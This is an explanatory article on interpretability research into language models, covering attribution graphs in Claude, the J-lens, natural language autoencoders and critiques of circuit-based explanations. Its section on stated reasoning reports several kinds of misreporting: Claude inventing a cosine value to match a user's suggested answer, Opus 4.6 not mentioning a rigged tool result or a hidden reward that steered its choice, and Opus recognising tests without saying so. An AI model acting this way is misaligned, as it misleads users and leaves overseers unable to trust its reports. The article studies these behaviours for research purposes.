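Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the prompt with something other than a capital. In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so some later part of the network must take a state as input and produce its capital.

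### Two routes to 95

To label the features involved in addition, Lindsey and colleagues recorded when each one was active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This makes the labels unusually exact. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two routes that run in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92.
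- The other finds the last digit. Its features respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route has to carry a 1, because the estimate already accounts for the tens. The last-digit route works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. Together, the two routes resemble the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in open models.

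Claude's features for 6 plus 9 are active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In one table of astronomical observations, a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a reasonable prediction for its end. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

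In the journal reference example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with features for 9 plus 9, whose sum ends in 8. Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the last-digit features affect the answer, though it doesn't test the route that estimates its size.

The result helps explain how models succeed at new tasks. Nobody trained Claude specifically to date journal volumes by adding, but it did so with a component that also handles ordinary sums. The same component can supply an intermediate result. When Claude completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, features for 4 plus 5 promoted the answer 9, but other features that respond to this type of expression led Claude to multiply the 9 by 3. How Claude detects that a reference or a table calls for addition is still unexplained.

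### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude produces one token at a time, and the researchers expected to find that it began the second line without any particular ending in mind and looked for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which helped set up a comparison that could end with "rabbit".

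When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. Claude ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases, usually writing a sentence that led up to it. In the carrot poem, steering the same features at any other token had no effect on the last word. This suggests that the features represent a planned ending, because a general tendency to mention rabbits would not depend on the position.

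However, Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan its rhymes, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the planned words.

### The same concept in three languages

Features can also help explain how a model applies what it has learned in one language to another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs shared features for smallness and for opposites, and had separate features for the language of the prompt. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms found using an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.

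The researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength, so the replacement did not fit perfectly into the computation. The shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones. So Claude seems to use a representation shared across languages, with English as the default.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The examples therefore show that Claude sometimes uses these mechanisms, but not how often. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of the model's computation. The correction terms are unexplained, and the researchers' simplified diagrams leave out much of the rest.

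The most serious gap is that a graph shows what information passes between positions but not why the attention heads attended to those positions. In the example with opposites, the step from "small" to "large" seems to depend on the features for opposites changing where the heads attend. The graph cannot show this, although it is arguably the most interesting step. A graph also cannot explain why a feature that one would expect to be active was inactive.

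The interventions also need careful interpretation, because the method holds some activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which makes certain effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in what Claude writes, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### Models with few connections

A replacement model only imitates the original. Another approach, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design, is to train a model that is easier to understand from the start. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task and examined the remaining circuit.

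In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Some components detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied this information to the end. The circuit was small enough to follow connection by connection, with no correction terms.

This approach makes models easier to read but less capable. Gao's team also found it difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Kimi K3 has trillions of weights. So far, the approach shows what a complete explanation of a simple skill looks like, but it does not directly explain the skills of chatbots already trained in the usual way.

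### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a way to read activations that takes less compute. The tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It refines the logit lens, which Hanna and colleagues used on GPT-2.

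The logit lens often fails early in the network, because layers can represent the same information differently. The J-lens therefore first translates each activation into the form that the final layer uses. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final state at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

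J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

They then calculated a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J · h),

where norm rescales the result and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the model is generally ready to say, as opposed to words that an activation promotes only in one particular context.

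One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The experiment with Texas and California was similar, but here the researchers also tested 50 two-step questions without selecting only those that worked. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

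The direction for "ant" might already contain some information about the number 6. If so, the experiment would not show whether the model takes an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the directions for the answers. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

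The J-lens can show several steps in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the list first, followed by "42" about 8% of the network's depth later and "49" near the end. Patching experiments confirmed that these were the depths where the intermediate results mattered.

These readable directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. The researchers call them a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes share a limited store of information. For two-step questions, this small part matters most. The researchers split their estimate of each intermediate concept into a part the lens could read and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. This latter rate fell to 6% when they prevented the readable part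 from changing in response.

Other abilities depend much less on the workspace. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout in both cases, so a concept can be readable without being part of the computation that produces the answer. When the researchers suppressed the whole workspace, the model failed at nearly all two-step questions but did about as well as before on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

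Unlike the attribution graphs, these experiments test which abilities depend on one kind of representation. But the J-lens directly covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Swaps involving number words often failed, perhaps because models calculate with small numbers in some other form. The researchers also cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the workspace. The J-lens works on open models, so outsiders can at least check the method. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, applies it to one in a small example.

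### Turning activations into sentences

A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't say how the concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to describe activations in full sentences. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

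‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained the two copies on text summaries that another Claude model had written. The descriptions still contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Statements are more often correct when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these in other ways.

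The researchers returned to the poem about the carrot with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to Claude's activation, the next line ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The result still supports the earlier finding with a different model and method.

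In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions helped the researchers decide what to look for, but did not identify the cause by themselves.

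### Stated reasoning and actual computation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had answered 36 + 59, which is much easier than tracing the computation. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before. Their graph is incomplete and might have missed a separate carrying step, but it shows no sign that Claude used the method it described.

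Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition in a different way from how it learns to add. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and imitating them helps it predict such text. Its own method of adding develops as training adjusts the weights, and need not match those explanations. Claude's account of its addition therefore correctly describes how to add, but is poor evidence of the method Claude used.

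Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be misleading too. In one problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4. Claude's written solution gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. According to the graph, Claude had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division by 5 moved the stated cosine away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different final answer, Claude's reasoning led to that one instead.

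In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, the graph showed a real calculation, and Claude gave the correct result whatever the user suggested. Written reasoning can therefore be accurate, but a reader may find the two solutions equally convincing.

Newer models also fail to mention things that affect their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer is 491 and told it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this and showed that this result influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did.

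In a second test, the researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Opus with the resulting difference. This made Opus give odd numbers much more often, so the reward had evidently influenced its choice.

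They also examined how often Opus seemed to recognise that it was being tested. In ten of 16 sets of evaluations, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers rewrote the test questions to look like ordinary requests and checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same. Such recognition would make behavioural tests harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

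A model's written reasoning can still help it reach an answer. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the workspace of Sonnet 4.5, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. They think the model stores intermediate results in its text that it would otherwise have to hold in the workspace. If so, the text contains some of the steps that lead to the answer, though it may omit others.

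### From one token to a long proof

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. OpenAI's unpublished proof about Yang-Mills theory has 1,147 pages. If each page has 500 tokens and each token takes an hour, tracing the whole proof would take one person almost 300 working years. If the method worked as often as it did on Claude 3.5 Haiku, about three-quarters of the graphs would not give a satisfying explanation.

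Researchers would not need to trace every token, since many only complete a word or repeat a symbol, and automated tools might shorten the work. But they would still have to find where the model made the important choices, and a choice may not happen at any single token. A model might try several approaches in its written reasoning, abandon most of them and settle on one gradually over thousands of tokens.

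A graph also treats everything the model has already written as part of the input. It might show that a line of the proof depends on a lemma (an auxiliary result) that the model stated 20 pages earlier. To explain why the model introduced the lemma, researchers would also have to trace that earlier passage, then whatever led to it, and then combine the graphs into one account, which the method does not provide a way to do.

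The newer tools make it quicker to search long texts, but they give less detail about how one step leads to the next. For example, the J-lens has shown that a model noticed a bug in a program it was reading. Programming requires such judgements, but this finding does not explain how a model designs a program whose parts work together. In the poem about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues could identify the plan because it was a single word that Claude used within the next line. The plan of a proof, however, involves relations between many statements, and its author may revise it while writing.

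## Whether the explanations found inside models are correct

An explanation of a model's internals can be wrong even if it fits every experiment researchers ran to test it. For example, the greater-than circuit recovered about 89% of GPT-2's score, but a different set of heads and MLPs might have done equally well. Several groups have therefore tested interpretability methods on networks small enough to examine exhaustively, on networks with random weights that had learned nothing, and on a computer chip that engineers already understood.

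### Faithful, complete and unique explanations

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when they disable, or ablate, everything else. A circuit is complete if it includes every part that contributes to the behaviour. The entire network is trivially faithful and complete, so a useful circuit must also be small. An explanation is unique if no conflicting explanation passes the same tests.

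The logic function XOR ("exclusive or") shows how these standards can come apart. It takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to look for "A but not B" and "B but not A" and accept either. Suppose a network has one neuron for each of these four conditions, which outputs 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and combines them as

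total = (A or B) − (A and B) + (A but not B) + (B but not A).

The network answers 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| A | B | "Or" minus "and" | Sum of the "but not" neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who disables the "but not" neurons finds that the other two still answer all four cases correctly, and may conclude that the network uses the first method. A colleague who disables the "or" and "and" neurons has equally good evidence for the second. Both circuits are perfectly faithful but incomplete. Either researcher could discover the mistake by disabling the proposed circuit instead of the rest of the network and seeing that the network still gives the right answers.

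Even when everyone agrees on the circuit, its neurons may have more than one interpretation. Suppose a second network has only two neurons. When zero, one or two inputs are 1, the first neuron's value is 0, 1 or 2, and the second's is 0, 0.5 or 1.5. The output, 3 × first − 4 × second, is then 0, 1 or 0, which is XOR. Each neuron is above 0 when at least one input is 1, and above 1 only when both are. An observer could therefore label the first neuron "or" and the second "and", or the other way round, and correctly predict the output with either labeling.

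An intervention can decide between these readings. When only one input is 1, the first neuron's value is 1. If the experimenter raises it to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1, the output rises from 1 to 4. If the neuron represented "and", the output should have fallen to 0, so the neuron acts as "or".

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Interventions do not always identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and test each one by removing the rest of the network.

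One tiny network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every neuron. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

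Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation when the search started with algorithms, and none did when it started with circuits.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and treat a circuit with one harmless extra connection as a different circuit. But the two algorithms that matched the same network do conflict, and both passed the kind of intervention test that researchers also use on LLMs.

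Choosing the smallest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would have exposed both incomplete circuits in the four-neuron network. Rival explanations that pass one test may also make different predictions on another, as the formulas for the Clock and the Pizza did.

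It is unclear how far the problem extends to LLMs. The number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logic functions at once, up to four, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each. An LLM performs a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations than its size suggests. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

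### Algorithms that fit any network

To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers must translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The translation is simple if each variable is represented by one neuron, but a variable may be spread over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

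One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order in both sentences or in the opposite order. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on two prompts and save the activations h and h* from the same layer.
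2. Translate both with a reversible function φ, which is supposed to put the variable for the order of names in certain entries.
3. Copy these entries from φ(h*) into φ(h), which gives a mixed list z.
4. Translate z back, continue the first run from the activation φ⁻¹(z), and compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Researchers train φ to maximize it, then measure it on new pairs of prompts.

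Sutter and colleagues proved that, if there are no restrictions on the translation φ, a perfect one exists between practically any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which holds for text. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that for every possible answer each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

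Roughly, the result holds because an activation that identifies the input contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's variables. A sufficiently complicated φ can compute those variables itself and, after the exchange, produce an activation that makes the network give the desired answer. The network then passes the test even if it never computes the variables.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included models with random weights, which cannot do it. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. When φ was a neural network of up to eight layers, they reached 100% accuracy even on the models with random weights. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a model uses the algorithm.

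One remedy is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate the activations but not perform complicated calculations on them. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own improvement. However, researchers have found concepts that models do not encode linearly, which a linear method could miss. The linear translation also sometimes did better than the model on the task, so it too may have learned part of the solution. Researchers had a similar debate about how powerful probes should be and never settled it.

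Another remedy is to test on new inputs. When the researchers trained the translation φ on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. Good results on inputs unlike those used in the search are therefore much better evidence. Hanna and colleagues similarly tested the greater-than circuit on sentences about the prices of luxury goods.

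This objection applies less to Prakash and colleagues' experiment with the two stories about drinks, because they copied a whole activation without training a translation. Still, other algorithms might also produce the instruction to fetch the first drink.

### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder's features by whether someone can describe what activates them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether easily described features are evidence that a model has learned anything.

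The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random numbers in place of the trained weights. In some copies, the random numbers had the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they also included a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

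Researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model with 70 billion weights read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. If it does this well, the description fits the feature.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random weights, so the scores seem to distinguish the two less well as models get larger.

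A random network can have readable features because text has a structure that the network passes on. A particular word occurs rarely and always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble this list in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can learn to detect the word. The description "active on the word *bridge*" would then be accurate, but it would describe the input rather than anything the network had learned.

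Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The trained models had evidently learned something that the readability score missed.

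Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine comparison. The best studies of features withstand this comparison because they also test what the features do. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude named Sacramento. A random network has no knowledge of capitals, so the same swap could not produce this result. Without an intervention, or at least a random baseline, a readable label is weak evidence of a learned computation.

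### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers sometimes report the share of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for, such as 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that such figures depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model, as well as on the circuit itself.

Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". GPT-2 should score "Mary" higher than "John", and the measure of faithfulness is how much of the difference the circuit preserves:

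faithfulness = 100 · [score(Mary) − score(John)] in the circuit / [score(Mary) − score(John)] in GPT-2.

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, obtained 87%. They had replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences that used three different names. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure:

- Disabling individual connections between components, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores.
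- Using outputs from single sentences instead of averages gave lower scores.
- Disabling components at every token position, instead of only the positions outside the circuit, also gave lower scores.

Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit scored "Mary" above "John" by a wider margin than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, meaning the circuit scored "John" above "Mary".

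The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose GPT-2 rates the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An explanation that holds on average may therefore fail for many of the sentences it is meant to explain.

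These differences arise partly because the tests answer different questions. Replacing outputs with those from similar sentences keeps the information the sentences share, so it suits studying how GPT-2 chooses between two names. Setting outputs to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so it suits studying how GPT-2 knows that a name is needed.

Miller and colleagues confirmed this in tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program rather than trained. One transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are identical for all texts of a given length. Replacing its signal with the signal from another text of that length therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes the network lose the positions. So whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on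 whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this transformer, and none had exactly recovered the circuit thought to be correct. The methods swapped signals between texts, but that circuit was the one needed when signals are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the methods and the correct circuit, all three methods found it. This is encouraging for the methods, but nobody has a correct circuit to compare against in a trained LLM.

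### A chip that engineers already understand

Before most of this work began, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar check on the methods of neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the processor started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could measure everything and remove any part, as interpretability researchers can with an open model.

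They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, including some that mattered for only one. The transistors that mattered only for *Donkey Kong* carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happen to be indispensable when that game starts, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specialized for it.

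The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity recovered real signals, including the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But a reader would not learn from these results how the chip works. Engineers explain it at a higher level, as a device that fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs the operation and stores the result.

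The experiment shows that removing a part can establish that the part is necessary without revealing what it does. Likewise, if a model gets worse at a task when researchers remove an attention head, the head might carry out a step of the task, or it might supply something more general that many tasks need.

The comparison is a weaker objection to carefully designed work on LLMs. Starting a game involves many different operations at once, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers often test a single operation. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that only adds, and Lindsey and colleagues recorded Claude's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Both studies also went beyond removing parts and proposed a calculation that predicts specific answers.

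Jonas and Kording recommended that scientists first test their methods on complex systems they already understand. The compiled transformers allow this for circuit methods, but they are tiny and run programs that people designed. A method that succeeds on them might still fail on an LLM, whose computations may be organised in ways no programmer would choose.

### Complete and partial understanding

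Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that systems like LLMs are too complex for a low-level explanation to succeed. The microprocessor partly supports this view, since a complete record of its transistors did not explain how it worked. But it also shows that a complex system can have a simple explanation at a higher level. Students learn how the chip works through its registers and adders, without following every transistor. It is an open question whether LLMs have such levels, because engineers deliberately divided the chip into modules, and nothing in training requires LLMs to be divided that way.

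Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and his colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should aim for partial but useful knowledge. For example, when researchers investigated Claude's unexpected switches into Russian, imperfect descriptions of its activations still led them to faulty training data.

That same year, Leo Gao, whose team trained the transformers with few connections, defended the goal of complete understanding. A partial explanation may miss a second mechanism that matters in a new situation, as either explanation of the four-neuron XOR network would. So far, though, the most complete explanations are of networks far less capable than commercial chatbots.

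Barez and colleagues call these two approaches pragmatic and ambitious, and describe four others. They say pragmatic researchers judge their work by tasks that stand in for their ultimate safety goals. How well these tasks represent those goals is an open problem.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a network may not care whether an explanation is unique. They cite a dispute about interventions that may work by activating pathways a model does not normally use. Defenders of the method replied partly that its explanations still allowed them to predict and change the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence if the goal is control, but a poor one if the goal is to explain the model's success, which requires showing how the model normally produces its answers.

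However, an explanation can be correct without being complete. Claude's last-digit features help determine the sum of 36 and 59 even if the explanation of the other route to the answer is incomplete. The risk is treating a correct explanation of one part of the computation as an explanation of the whole ability.

Both sides must assume that people can understand at least some parts of a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption openly and call it explanatory optimism, the view that neural networks have explanations people could come to understand. The assumption could be wrong, because a network could compute correct answers through a huge number of small interactions that have no shorter description, or through concepts that people cannot learn.

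There is some evidence that people can understand the mechanisms inside models. The rotation scheme for modular addition is compact, and mathematicians already had the concepts to describe it. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, cites the interpretable circuits and orderly patterns that researchers have found in language and image models. But researchers tend to publish the mechanisms they can understand, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge about their own examples, so we can't tell from these successes what share of a model is understandable.

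In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Nick Cammarata makes the stronger claim that most neurons are legible. If he is right, neurons may be more useful units than researchers who turned to sparse autoencoders believed. But Heap and colleagues' results, though they concern autoencoder features rather than single neurons, are a reason to ask for more than legibility. Comparing neurons in trained and random networks would help show how much of their apparent meaning comes from training. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together, just as a list of a computer's adders and registers would not explain the program it runs.

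### Standards for a good explanation

Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, because researchers test such claims in different ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

Barez and colleagues set out basic causal ideas, including necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other components. In the four-neuron XOR network, each pair of neurons is sufficient but neither is necessary. In the microprocessor, 1,560 transistors are each necessary for all three games, but none of them could run a game alone. Researchers who test only one of these properties can easily misjudge a component's role.

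Barez and colleagues also cite recent calls for claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. A claim about a circuit is falsifiable only if researchers specify which behaviour it explains, which inputs it covers and what result would count against it. "Exchanging these features will change the last digit from 5 to 8" is much easier to refute than "These heads are involved in arithmetic", and Lindsey and colleagues tested a prediction of the first kind on the journal reference. A prediction is more convincing if researchers make it before the experiment and rival explanations imply a different result.

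Other researchers need the model, the prompts and the exact ablation method to reproduce a result. Miller and colleagues could re-examine Wang's circuit because GPT-2 is public. Outsiders can try Anthropic's methods on open models, but success there would not confirm that Claude adds 36 and 59 by the two routes in the graph.

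## Evidence from training data and the course of training

A complete circuit diagram of how Claude adds 36 and 59 would show which features supply the last digit and how they combine with the estimate of the sum's size. It would not show whether Claude learned this from school exercises, price lists or computer programs, or why training produced these features instead of a list of stored answers. Disabling parts of the finished network would not answer these questions either because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it can show that a model needs an attention head now, but not that the model gained its ability because the head formed.

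Researchers get the most direct evidence of where a model's abilities come from by changing its training and seeing how the resulting model differs. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so they often rely on methods that need less.

### Estimating the effect of one document

The obvious way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to train the model again without it and compare the two models. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million documents by their contribution, which would have taken 5 million training runs. They used influence functions instead, which estimate the result without retraining. Suppose a document had counted slightly more in training, by a small extra weight ε. Its influence is the resulting change in the model's loss on an answer, the penalty for giving that answer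 a low probability:

influence = change in loss(answer) / ε

A toy model with a single weight w shows how this works. Its "documents" are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and training picks the w with the smallest average squared distance from them, which is 5. If the document 9 counts more by ε = 0.01, the best w rises to about 5.04. On a question whose right answer is 6, the loss (w − 6)² then falls from 1 to about 0.92. Dividing this change by ε gives an influence of about −8, which is negative because the document helped. The document 2 lowers w when it counts more, and its influence is +6.

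Nobody has to retrain the toy model to get these numbers, because calculus gives them directly:

influence = −g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g is the slope of the loss, which is −2 for the answer and −8 for the document 9. H measures how sharply the average loss over all the documents curves around the trained weight, and is 2. The result is −(−2) · ½ · (−8) = −8.

In an LLM, each g has one entry per weight, and H has one for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries. Ruis and colleagues therefore used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and considers only the MLP weights. They also had to check that changes in loss correspond to changes in accuracy. When they removed the most influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model and trained it again, its accuracy fell significantly more than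 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen documents.

### Facts and procedures

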